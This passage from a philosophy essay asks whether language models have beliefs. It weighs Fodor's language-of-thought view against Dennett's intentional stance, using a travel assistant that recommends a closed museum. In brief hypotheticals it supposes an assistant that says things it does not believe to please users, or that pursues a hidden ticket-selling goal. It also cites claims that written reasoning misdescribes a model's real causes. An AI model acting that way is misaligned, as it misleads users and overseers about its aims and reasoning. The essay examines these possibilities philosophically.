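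The argument makes a good case that representations have parts that can be recombined, but those parts need not belong to a language. For example, anyone who can draw a map with the museum north of the river can draw one with the museum south of it. Fodor's defenders can answer that maps are bad at expressing "if", "not" and "every", and M is about every Monday. But a wall calendar with the Mondays crossed out expresses M fairly well for the days it covers. Crossing out the Mondays also crosses out 5 October, so a system that stored M as a marked calendar would represent C without a further inference. Which consequences a believer has to work out therefore depends on the format of its representations. The assistant missed C, which is some evidence that it does not store opening hours as a calendar.

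Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at neural networks. They granted that a network could be trained to be systematic, but thought it could as easily be trained not to be, so its design would not explain systematicity. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that the dispute continues. They cite Lake and Baroni (2023), who trained a network to recombine words in ways that resemble what people do, but also mention that models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". This is not quite the failure Fodor had in mind, because the model can process both sentences. If a network does turn out to be as systematic as people are, its behaviour alone would not show whether it had developed something like an internal language during training or whether systematic thought does not require one.

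### Beliefs without a sentence of their own

Daniel Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, gives the counterexample of a chess program that tended to get its queen out early. The designer of a rival program had complained that this program thought it should do so. The remark was apt and useful, since an opponent who believed it could expect to chase the queen around the board. But none of the program's explicit representations meant that it should get its queen out early, and the tendency emerged from rules about other things. If the designer's remark was literally true, the program had a belief without an internal sentence that expressed it, and Fodor's definition is wrong.

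Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* by separating the rules a system follows from the data it works on. Programmers can build a rule into a machine without representing it explicitly, but the machine needs explicit representations of whatever it reasons about. His slogan was "No intentional causation without explicit representation". The chess program works on representations of particular positions and moves. It has no representation of the idea that queens should come out early, so on Fodor's account that idea is our summary of its play and not one of its beliefs.

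Unlike Dennett's program, a human player who believes the maxim can cite it as a reason, weigh it against other maxims, and drop it when a coach explains why it is bad. Suppose the assistant likewise never proposes the museum for a Monday, but only because training made the word "museum" unlikely in plans that mention Mondays, with no state anywhere that means M. Fodor would have to say that it does not believe M. But we readily say that people believe things they have never explicitly thought, when our only evidence is a steady pattern in what they do. Fodor has to treat some of this talk as loose.

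The other well-known objection comes from implicit beliefs. You presumably believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and you probably believed it last week, even though you had never thought about it.

The usual reply is that people derive such beliefs from a stored core, which here might include "zebras are animals", "wild animals do not wear clothes" and "overcoats are clothes". Under Fodor's definition, revised in this way, S believes p if S has an internal sentence that means p or can easily derive one from the internal sentences S has.

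But some derivations are easier than others, and it is difficult to say which are easy enough, as with the derivation that 97 is prime. If we measure ease by time, a faster processor gives a machine more beliefs, even if its stored core and rules stay the same. If we count steps instead, we have to set a maximum and always count from the stored core. Otherwise each derived belief could serve as a starting point for the next, and even the most remote consequences would count as believed.

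The museum example raises a further problem. The assistant could derive C from M and D in a couple of steps, and it did so as soon as the user asked, "Are you sure it's open that day?" So by any reasonable measure of ease, it already believed C when it recommended the museum for 5 October, which seems wrong. One could require that the system tend to derive the conclusion when it bears on what the system is doing, and not only when someone asks about it. This correctly implies that the assistant did not yet believe C. But it also makes what a system believes depend on its situation, and internal sentences were attractive partly because they are either there or not.

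A stricter representationalist could deny that you believed anything about zebras and overcoats last week. On this view, you were only disposed to form the belief once the question came up, and you formed it when you read the sentence. The philosopher Robert Audi draws this distinction between having a belief and being disposed to acquire one. This reply keeps Fodor's original definition but makes many ordinary reports false, such as the report that someone has always believed that there are fewer than a hundred planets. The representationalist must either reject such reports or accept that belief is partly a matter of dispositions. Accepting a role for dispositions doesn't turn the view into dispositionalism, since the derivations still have to start from something represented.

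### When an internal state represents something

All this assumes that internal states can mean something, and that we need to look inside a system rather than only observe its behaviour. Grzankowski (2024) defends looking inside in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2, but he was reacting to small, unintended cues from the people around him. When a child passes a psychological test, we can infer that the behaviour has a similar cause to an adult's, because we have good reason to think their brains work in much the same way. We have no such knowledge about a language model that passes the same test, and the model has also been trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski argues that similar answers are weaker evidence of a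 similar cause when they come from a very different kind of system, though he does not think that a machine must be built like a person.

Most theories of what makes an internal state represent something use some combination of three conditions: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

Carrying information is the least demanding. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is 1. Looser definitions require only that the state change the probability. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

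I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know Y. Suppose the museum is closed on half of the days users ask about. A unit in the network that is on exactly when the museum is closed that day carries one bit of information about whether it is closed. If the unit is right on only 90% of open days and 90% of closed days, it carries about 0.53 bits. If it switches on and off regardless of whether the museum is closed, it carries none.

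Carrying information about something cannot be enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about streets. Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that doing so must enable it to behave reliably in relation to the thing represented, and that the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but does not claim they are necessary. The behaviour need not succeed, since someone who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map of Toronto.

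Explaining how a state can be in error is harder. Information in Dretske's strict sense cannot be false, just as the museum's door controller could not falsely know that the door was locked. Most theories appeal to a state's function, which allows for error but often leaves open exactly what the state represents. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. A toad that snaps at a rolling bead has made a mistake if the content is "fly", but not if it is "small, dark, moving thing". Similarly, a state that training selected in the assistant might represent that the museum is closed on Mondays, or only that texts about the museum tend to say so.

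### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for language models

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions taken from the leading theories. The first two are that internal states carry information about the world and that they help cause the system's outputs. The evidence for these two comes mostly from probes and from experiments in which researchers alter a network's activations and its outputs change to match.

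Fodor also required that representations interact roughly as commonsense psychology says thoughts do. On this requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Musker and Pavlick (2023) on words such as "mop". People call something a mop partly because of why somebody made it, but this matters little once they know its physical structure and how someone is using it. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories that varied these three factors. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it for another spill. GPT-4 was less willing to apply the word whenever any factor was wrong, and, as with people, the object's structure and use affected its answers more than its history did. Musker and Pavlick had only GPT-4's answers, so they declined to conclude that it has an internal causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein think that conclusion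 becomes more reasonable given the internal models that researchers have found in other networks. Those findings are rather weak support, because they leave open whether GPT-4 handles mops in the same way.

Some theories require that relations among representations mirror relations among the things represented. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. When all the examples in the prompt involved north and east, the model could still answer correctly about south and west. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the whole scheme, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating memorised text. In a similar test with colours, examples that paired reds with numerical colour codes helped it find the codes for blues. GPT-3 evidently had some grasp of the relations among directions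 and among colours. But as Goldstein and Levinstein accept, a matching structure does not determine what a representation is about, because many different sets of things can share a structure.

The last condition is that a process of selection produced the representations. Training keeps weight changes that reduce prediction error, somewhat as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably think it makes no difference that mutations are random and changes in training are not, since both processes make it meaningful to say that a state works properly or fails.

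They also report results that point the other way. For example, some researchers think that a network trained on the board game Othello chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein add that these conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent. Their evidence is good support for claim (b), that language models have states that can be accurate or inaccurate. It helps less in deciding whether a given model has such a state for M, let alone a separate one.

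A system can also represent M without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and leave open whether language models have these. Small changes in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. If a state that means M guides the assistant's answers about opening hours but not its plans for Mondays, it is doubtful that the state plays the role of a belief.

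They consider two explanations for this instability. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would explain why the assistant seems to believe different things on different days, but "the assistant believes M" would then be true of only one conversation at a time, which is not what people usually mean by it. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. This is possible, but unless we had some way to find out what the model believes other than from what it says, we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

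Agents that write and test software provide stronger evidence of stable dispositions, since they pursue a goal through many steps and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this evidence hard to dismiss, but they point out that users set the goals, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and several layers of training and instruction influence their behaviour at once. They expect the matter to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

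### Truth as the standard of belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues grant that language models have internal representations and ask why any of these should count as beliefs. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective even if it makes me a more confident cook, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining it just because it is false.

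They then argue that what a language model's internal states are supposed to do depends on what the model is supposed to do. Pre-training optimises only the prediction of text, so a pre-trained model's states are correct if they help with that, whether or not they are true. This standard applies even to a detailed internal model of the world. If a simpler but false picture of the world predicted the text better, the false picture would be correct by this standard. They conclude that none of these states are beliefs.

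This argument seems to prove too much. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, and an animal may do better if it takes every rustle in the grass for a predator. If the final test in a selection process set the standard for every state the process produced, human beliefs would not have truth as their standard either. But a process can select for a means as well as an end. Hearts evolved because pumping blood helped animals to reproduce, and a heart that fails to pump blood is defective even in an animal that never breeds. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that tracking the world is an efficient means for language models to predict the next word. If so, tracking the world might be the function of some states of a pre-trained model.

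Hofweber and colleagues are still right that the best prediction of what a text says next can be false. A model continuing an out-of-date guidebook should predict "closed on Tuesdays" if the guidebook says so. To do this well, it might represent both when the museum really closes and what the guidebook says, or only what various texts say. In the second case, we could hardly say that the model had been selected to get the museum's hours right. So whether pre-training supplies the standard depends on which of these it produces.

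Hofweber and colleagues think that later training may turn a model's internal states into beliefs. They reason, much as Mollo and Millière did, that if raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth. Perception through a camera might have the same effect, as might training on text that developers chose because it was true.

Human raters can reward only what they take to be true, so if they all wrongly think that the museum closes on Tuesdays, training will favour "closed on Tuesdays". This could suggest that the standard is agreement with the raters. But teachers also correct children according to what the teachers believe, and we do not conclude that the children's beliefs aim only at agreement with teachers. Unlike a model that receives only ratings, however, children can check some of what they hear against the world. A model is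 closer to the child if it can look up the museum's hours and developers reward it for getting them right.

The role Hofweber and colleagues give to purpose has the odd result that two identical networks can differ in whether they have beliefs. Suppose that two developers train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because its articles are true and the other because the file happened to be on the computer, and the networks end up with the same weights. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, the first network may have beliefs, but the second does not get any from this training. Anyone who thinks that function depends on history has to accept cases like this. But since the two networks will do the same things, it is hard to use the account to explain what a network does.

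The account does clarify when an assistant that contradicts itself is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational system, which breaks rational norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which none apply. A pre-trained model learns from text full of contradictions, so they see no reason why it ought to be consistent. Once truth becomes the standard for its states, contradictory states are defective, because they cannot all be true. An assistant that denied C while believing M and D would then be irrational, whereas without that standard its outputs would merely be inconsistent. Failing to think of C is a lesser fault, since M and D can both be true while the assistant has no view about C.

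### Listing a machine's attitudes

If beliefs are internal states, it should be possible in principle to find them and write them down. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme to do this. Much existing work looks for the concepts that are active in a network. Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, since it may represent that people in some group are often refused loans either as a belief or as a goal.

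Chalmers calls the ideal tool a thought logger. It would take a full description of a system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. To build a thought logger, we would need a theory of which computational states have which contents, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably combine information, which concerns what causes a state, with use, which concerns what the state causes.

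The choice of theory matters for Dennett's chess program, because a log that listed only explicit representations would have no entry about getting the queen out early. Chalmers's research programme does not depend on Fodor being right, since Chalmers does not require an internal language and allows maps and other representations unlike sentences.

Chalmers also notes that a complete log may be impossible. If a system believes p, it arguably has a standing belief that "p or q" for every q, and there are infinitely many qs. The case of William III and nuclear war shows why this is open to dispute. But even if we allow only the qs that the system can represent, there may be infinitely many. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or only the most significant attitudes, or letting people search for the attitudes that interest them. Active judgments suit Fodor's theory best, because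 each of them should have a vehicle. If we want standing beliefs as well, it would be natural to list the stored core, but the log's readers would then have to decide which easy consequences to count as beliefs.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Chalmers warns that these texts, though they seem to be the model's own log, leave a lot out and often misdescribe what led to the answer. If the written reasoning includes "the museum is closed on Mondays", that sentence may therefore not have been among the causes of the recommendation that follows.

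### Agents with written memories

In some systems, written sentences are clearly among the causes of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a file of English sentences that record what it has observed, what it plans and what it wants. A program scores these sentences for importance and relevance and gives a selection to the language model, which writes general reflections and a plan for the day that are added to the file. One agent's file contained a statement that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans.

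According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, such agents meet Fodor's own conditions for having beliefs and desires, with English as their language of thought. The sentences in the file can be true or false, they help cause what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behaviour fairly well by reasoning about it as we would about a person with those beliefs and desires.

These agents also make the failure of closure easy to see. Suppose an agent's file contains M and D but not C. If the program selects M for the day's plan and leaves out D, the language model cannot infer C from the file, and the agent may set off for the museum on 5 October. Once the model infers C and the program saves it, anyone can read the new sentence in the file. Researchers could also test whether M plays the role of a belief by changing "Mondays" to "Tuesdays" in the file and checking whether the agent's plans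 change.

One might object that the sentences mean something only because English speakers gave them their meanings, as with the words in a notebook. But Andy Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can hold a person's beliefs. In their example, Otto, a man with memory loss who always consults his notebook, believes that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street because the address is written there. If they are right about Otto, an agent's file could hold beliefs for similar reasons. If they are wrong, the sentences might still have a meaning for the agent itself. That would depend on how the language model processes them, which raises the questions about information, use and error again.

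The file is also unlikely to contain everything the agent believes, if it believes anything. No file in Smallville needs to include the fact that zebras do not wear overcoats, because the language model can produce that answer from its weights. The weights can also conflict with the file. If the file contains the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays", but the model's training leads the agent to plan Monday visits anyway, then the agent has that sentence stored where its beliefs are supposed to be but does not act as if it were true.

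## The view that predictability from the intentional stance is enough

An interpretivist would give little weight to a sentence in an agent's memory file if the agent does not act on it. On this view, the agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays only if treating it as having that belief helps us predict what it does, whatever the file contains. If this does help, the agent may well have the belief, even if no part of it encodes that proposition.

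### The three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. A cook uses this stance to predict that food will burn if the pot stays on the stove. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its designers, or evolution, made it to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But to predict what the clock will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

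From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, in four steps:

1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett starts by assuming that the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone watched a friend load a gun, we assume they believe it is loaded, and would need an unusual story to accept that they don't. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually mentions true beliefs. For example, the assistant might believe that the museum opens on Mondays because it correctly believes that a web page lists it as open then, and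 has no information that the page is out of date.

The intentional stance rarely predicts exactly what a system will do. In chess, it usually narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. For the travel assistant, it might predict that a Monday plan will leave out the museum, but not how the assistant will word the plan.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, a system believes p if and only if it is predictable in this way and the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes p among its beliefs. Dennett applies the stance to people, dogs, clams and chess computers, and says it works a little even for a thermostat.

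One objection is that this view makes everything a believer. A lectern, for example, behaves as we would predict if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictions.

On this view, what a system believes does not directly depend on how it works inside. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, reports Dennett's example of two robot copies of a woman called Mary. Ruth works internally much as Mary does, while Sally produces the same actions by a quite different method. Attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well, so on Dennett's view both robots have those beliefs. By the same reasoning, he can say that a chess program believes something it does not explicitly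 represent.

Dennett thought that anything as versatile as a person must have a rich internal organisation, and he expected some loose version of Fodor's internal language to prove correct for human brains. But he regarded this as a guess about how brains work, and if it were wrong, that would not show that people lack beliefs. His order of explanation is the reverse of Fodor's. On Dennett's account, we first find that the intentional stance works on a system, and then interpret some of its internal states as representations because of their role in guiding its behaviour.

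### Why this is not mere pretence

An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could predict people just as easily by tracking every particle in their bodies. If beliefs are only a predictor's shortcut, it seems the Martians could correctly say that we have none.

Dennett answers that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether the stance would succeed is an objective fact. Suppose that a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and that Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see this, they have missed something real.

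*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more general test for whether a pattern is real. On this test, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone notices the pattern. Dennett illustrates the test with six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by a program that alternates blocks of black and white dots and then adds random errors. We could describe any of the pictures by listing all 900 dots. For the picture with about 1% noise, describing the blocks and then listing the exceptions is much shorter. For the one with 50% noise, no description is shorter than the full list.

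To apply the test to the assistant, suppose we record whether the museum appears in each of 100 Monday plans. A simple record takes 100 bits, one per plan. If the museum appears in only four plans, we can write that the assistant leaves it out except in plans 12, 37, 58 and 90. It takes 7 bits to pick out one plan from 100, so the exceptions take 28 bits, plus a little more for the general statement. But if the museum appears at random in 50 of the plans, the exceptions would take 350 bits, and it would be shorter to copy out the record.

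So far, our short description covers only the fact that the assistant leaves the museum out of its plans for Mondays. A dislike of museums could also explain this, unless the assistant recommends the museum on other days. A habit of avoiding the word "museum" near the word "Monday" would explain the plans too, but not why the assistant warns users who propose a Monday visit in their own words, or suggests going on Sunday instead. The case for attributing a belief in M is that this one attribution shortens our description of many kinds of behaviour.

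Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict whether the chair will tip over, even though nobody expects to find it by taking the chair apart. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it doesn't help us predict anything.

Dennett did not always put his view this way. Stich quotes earlier passages in which Dennett calls beliefs "idealized fictions", and complains that Dennett makes bold claims and then seems to take them back. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though in practice we cannot do without talking as if there were. *Real Patterns* gives a more stable account,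 which Dennett calls a mild realism. It says that there are beliefs, because there are patterns that we cannot describe as briefly in any other way.

Prediction alone may still not be enough. Dennett conceded that people would not be genuine believers if they turned out to be organic puppets that Martians controlled by radio. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance, so Dennett should have no reason to deny them beliefs. The same problem arises if a person secretly types all of a chatbot's answers. We could predict the answers by attributing beliefs to the chatbot, but the beliefs would be the typist's. Dennett could reply that the real pattern belongs to the chatbot and the typist together, but we then need to look at what produces the behaviour to decide whose beliefs they are.

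In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) expects many people to find Dennett's definition of an intentional system too dependent on interpreters. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. This test handles the typist case better, because the chatbot's beliefs would predict its answers but would not explain them.

### Davidson's and Lewis's interpreters

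Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended similar views in the 1970s by considering how to interpret a complete stranger. Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences the stranger holds true and in what circumstances. Suppose the stranger holds a sentence true whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that it is sunny, in which case the stranger is always wrong. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, on which we should interpret the stranger as consistent and mostly right, by our own standards, as far as we plausibly can. He thought that even mistakes need a background of true beliefs, since someone who believes nothing true about museums can hardly have a false belief about one.

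Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl. Lewis asks which beliefs, desires and meanings these facts determine, not how anyone could find them out. His version of charity gives Karl roughly the beliefs we would have had with Karl's evidence and upbringing, even if they are false. Lewis also requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

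Dennett's version sets the weakest conditions for having beliefs. Davidson held that only creatures with a language can have beliefs, whereas Dennett attributes them to clams. Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour, so how Sally works would matter more to him than to Dennett.

Davidson's method starts from sentences that the speaker holds true. Chatbots produce huge numbers of sentences, but when they write a story or play a character, they produce sentences that they do not hold true, if they hold any true at all. On Lewis's version of charity, if nearly every text in the assistant's training data says that the museum closes on Tuesdays, then the assistant should probably believe that, because we would believe it with the same evidence. Davidson's charity would instead push us towards attributing M, since M is true.

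### Perfect rationality and actual believers

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we start by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply and hold no contradictory beliefs, and then revise downward as circumstances dictate. Actual people do not satisfy the first assumption, closure under logical consequence. Dennett thinks a predictor needs only to be confident that the system will reach the implications that matter for what it is about to do, without listing all of the infinitely many implications. He sets aside the question of what to say when the system does not reach the ones that matter.

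Stich argues that this question matters most. If an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the spacecraft into a spin, we might explain that the computer was down and the astronaut miscalculated the setting by hand. Or we might explain that the astronaut knew about a nearby asteroid, and could even see it through the window, but forgot to allow for its gravity. We give explanations like these all the time, but they make no sense for an ideally rational agent, who never miscalculates or overlooks a known fact. If belief in the ideal sense were the only kind, we would have to give them up, along with the psychological study of reasoning errors.

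Dennett wrote that when our predictions about people fail, we look for facts they missed or goals we misjudged before we question their rationality. Stich thinks this is plainly wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

But Stich agrees that some failures are harder to accept, and he gives two examples from a factory. Oscar, an engineer, has data that logically imply that an explosion is likely. He has an excellent excuse for not realising this, because nobody can show it until a mathematician proves a new theorem six months after the explosion. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If he failed to, he could not excuse himself by saying that he had memorised the rule, saw the light and was paying attention,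 but that it never occurred to him to do so. We would suspect that he had not learned the rule, had not seen the light, or had a hidden motive.

Stich concludes that we compare other people with ourselves and not with an ideal. When we say that someone believes p, we mean roughly that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "p" sincerely. The similarity includes the inferences the state enters into. We can therefore easily describe what someone believes when they make familiar mistakes, but we struggle when they reason in a way we can't imagine doing ourselves. An awkward consequence is that Stich's account would give us less reason to describe a language model's states with our sentences if it made a few mistakes very unlike ours than if it made many familiar ones.

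Stich's paper first appeared in 1981, together with a reply by Dennett, "Making Sense of Ourselves". In it, Dennett denies defining rationality as believing every consequence of one's beliefs, or as following any particular system of logic. He uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and we can change our minds about which ways deserve it. He also argues that Stich's alternative depends on norms after all, because to work out what we would believe in someone else's position, we mostly ask what we would have reason to believe there.

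Dennett asks exactly what a boy selling lemonade believes when he gives the wrong change. The boy presumably believes that he gave the right change, but his beliefs about coins and prices imply that he did not. No list of beliefs makes his mistake reasonable. To explain it, we have to move to the design stance and describe how he does sums and where the process went wrong.

Stich seems right that we can truly report the boy's beliefs although he has missed an implication, and Dennett seems right that these beliefs do not explain why he missed it. But if rationality does not require people to believe everything their beliefs imply, then assuming that they do can only be a convenient starting point.

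### How much inference belief requires

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) offers a weaker requirement. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem appropriate given what it wants. It must also sometimes remove inconsistencies among its beliefs. Cherniak thought that a system that met no such requirement could not have beliefs, and that no finite system could meet a requirement of ideal rationality.

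Cherniak showed how far out of reach the ideal is. One can check whether a set of statements is consistent by writing out a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. A table for 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. He calculated that a computer checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton could not have finished a larger table since the universe began. Other methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast for every set of statements, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

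Cherniak's condition allows an assistant to believe M and D (5 October 2026 is a Monday) but miss C (the museum is closed on 5 October 2026), because no single inference is compulsory. But the condition is vague, since Cherniak does not say how many inferences are enough. Otto's case suggests that we shouldn't simply count them, because missing one obvious consequence can matter more than missing a hundred obscure ones.

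Dennett himself had worried about how rational a system must be to have beliefs. In a passage that Stich quotes, he lets T stand for the set of steps by which a system gets from some beliefs to others. An ideal system's T would contain every valid step. An actual system's T contains fewer, but it can't be empty if the system has beliefs. Dennett doubted that anything could justify choosing one set between these extremes. He compared such a choice to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

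The comparison is good if we choose T only after seeing the mistakes, because any behaviour fits some set of beliefs together with a list of inferences the system happened not to make. But we can also state a limit in advance and test it. We might suppose that the assistant combines opening hours with dates when the user names the weekday, but often not when the user gives only the date. This implies that "Monday 5 October" will produce better plans than "5 October", and that the same will be true for restaurants and shops. If these predictions succeed, the revision was not merely fitted to one failure.

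A limit like this is a claim about how the assistant works, as Dennett partly conceded. He wrote that we predict lapses from loose generalisations about human weakness, and that rigorous versions of these would belong to the design or physical stance. He later accepted that everyday attributions add a good deal of such knowledge to a framework of rationality. So in practice we predict people by combining the intentional stance with facts about their particular limits, and we would have to predict the assistant in the same way. The belief in M is still worth attributing as long as this combination predicts better with it than without it.

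### A plan for 5 October

A user writes, "Plan a day in the city for me on 5 October 2026." The assistant has told other users that the museum is closed on Mondays, and it has a calendar. We therefore attribute to it the beliefs that the museum is closed on Mondays and that 5 October 2026 is a Monday, and the desire to produce a plan the user can follow. A rational agent with these beliefs and this desire would infer that the museum will be closed that day, so we predict that the plan will leave it out.

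If the plan includes the museum at eleven o'clock, the prediction has failed, but we cannot tell from this which attribution to give up. Several revisions would fit, and they lead to different predictions about the machine's answers to further questions.

| Revision | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not believe D | It gives the wrong weekday for 5 October, or none, but drops the museum once the user says that the date is a Monday |
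| It believes M and D but has not connected them | It gives the right weekday if asked, and drops the museum once both facts come up together |
| It has another goal, such as selling museum tickets | It keeps recommending the museum when reminded of the date, and does so less if it has no tickets to sell |
| It does not believe M | It includes the museum in plans for "Monday" about as often as in plans for other days |

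One bad plan is therefore weak evidence against M. If the assistant drops the museum as soon as the user mentions Monday, the best explanation is that it had failed to connect M and D, which requires only a small revision. If it puts the museum in most of its Monday plans, even when the user has said "Monday", it is more like Otto. We could still attribute the belief by supposing that the assistant forgets M whenever it plans, but then M would no longer help us predict its plans.

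The belief need not disappear at an exact number of failures. On Dennett's account, we should stop attributing M when some simpler description predicts the assistant's behaviour equally well. In the worst case, that description might be that the assistant prints "The museum is closed on Mondays" when asked about opening hours. Attributing M would then add only false predictions about what else the assistant will do.

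### How precisely behaviour can fix what is believed

Even when an attribution works well, another might work equally well. Dennett gives the example of a thermostat. We might say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. Its internal organisation justifies only the description that it believes something is too low. If we give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, facts about the climate of Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition leaves fewer other places where it would work properly. We then have reason to describe its states more specifically. The same reasoning supports fairly specific descriptions of a travel assistant that can look up opening hours, read maps and book tickets.

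Other ambiguities remain however many connections we add. The proposition that there is no Monday on which the museum is open is logically equivalent to M (taking "closed" to mean "not open"), so an ideally rational agent believes both or neither, and the two beliefs would justify exactly the same plans. The same is true of M combined with any truth of arithmetic. We therefore cannot tell these beliefs apart while we assume perfect rationality. Once we revise that assumption downward, we sometimes can, because an imperfect system may accept one sentence and hesitate over a more complicated one, but this is evidence about how the system responds to particular sentences.

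Dennett uses a separate term, "opinion", for such cases. An opinion, in his sense, is roughly a bet on the truth of a particular sentence. Only creatures that use language have opinions, but a dog can have beliefs. Dennett supposes, for the sake of argument, that the entire physics of the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus was false. Democritus would then have had many false opinions, but far more true beliefs about ordinary things, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

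Dennett also warns that language can make beliefs seem more precise than they are. If I order baked beans and the waiter asks "How many?", I can give a number, but I had none in mind when I ordered. Similarly, if we ask the assistant whether "closed on Mondays" covers public holidays, it will probably answer, but that does not show that its earlier belief already settled the matter.

On this distinction, an assistant that affirms "The museum is closed on Mondays" whenever asked but plans Monday visits anyway has something like the opinion without the belief. Opinions are also less closely tied to their consequences than beliefs are, since someone can bet on the sentences for M and D without having considered the sentence for C. But Dennett introduced opinions as a sophisticated addition to a large stock of everyday beliefs. A chatbot that only answers questions may have little besides its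 responses to sentences, and it is not clear that a bet on a sentence means the same thing for it.

More worryingly, quite different sets of beliefs and desires might each explain everything a system does. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two translations of a language could both fit all the speakers' behaviour and yet conflict. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies his argument to Chalmers's proposal for a thought logger, which would print a running list of a machine's attitudes. If several incompatible lists fit all the evidence and satisfy all the rules for interpretation, no single list is correct, and the log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find stricter rules.

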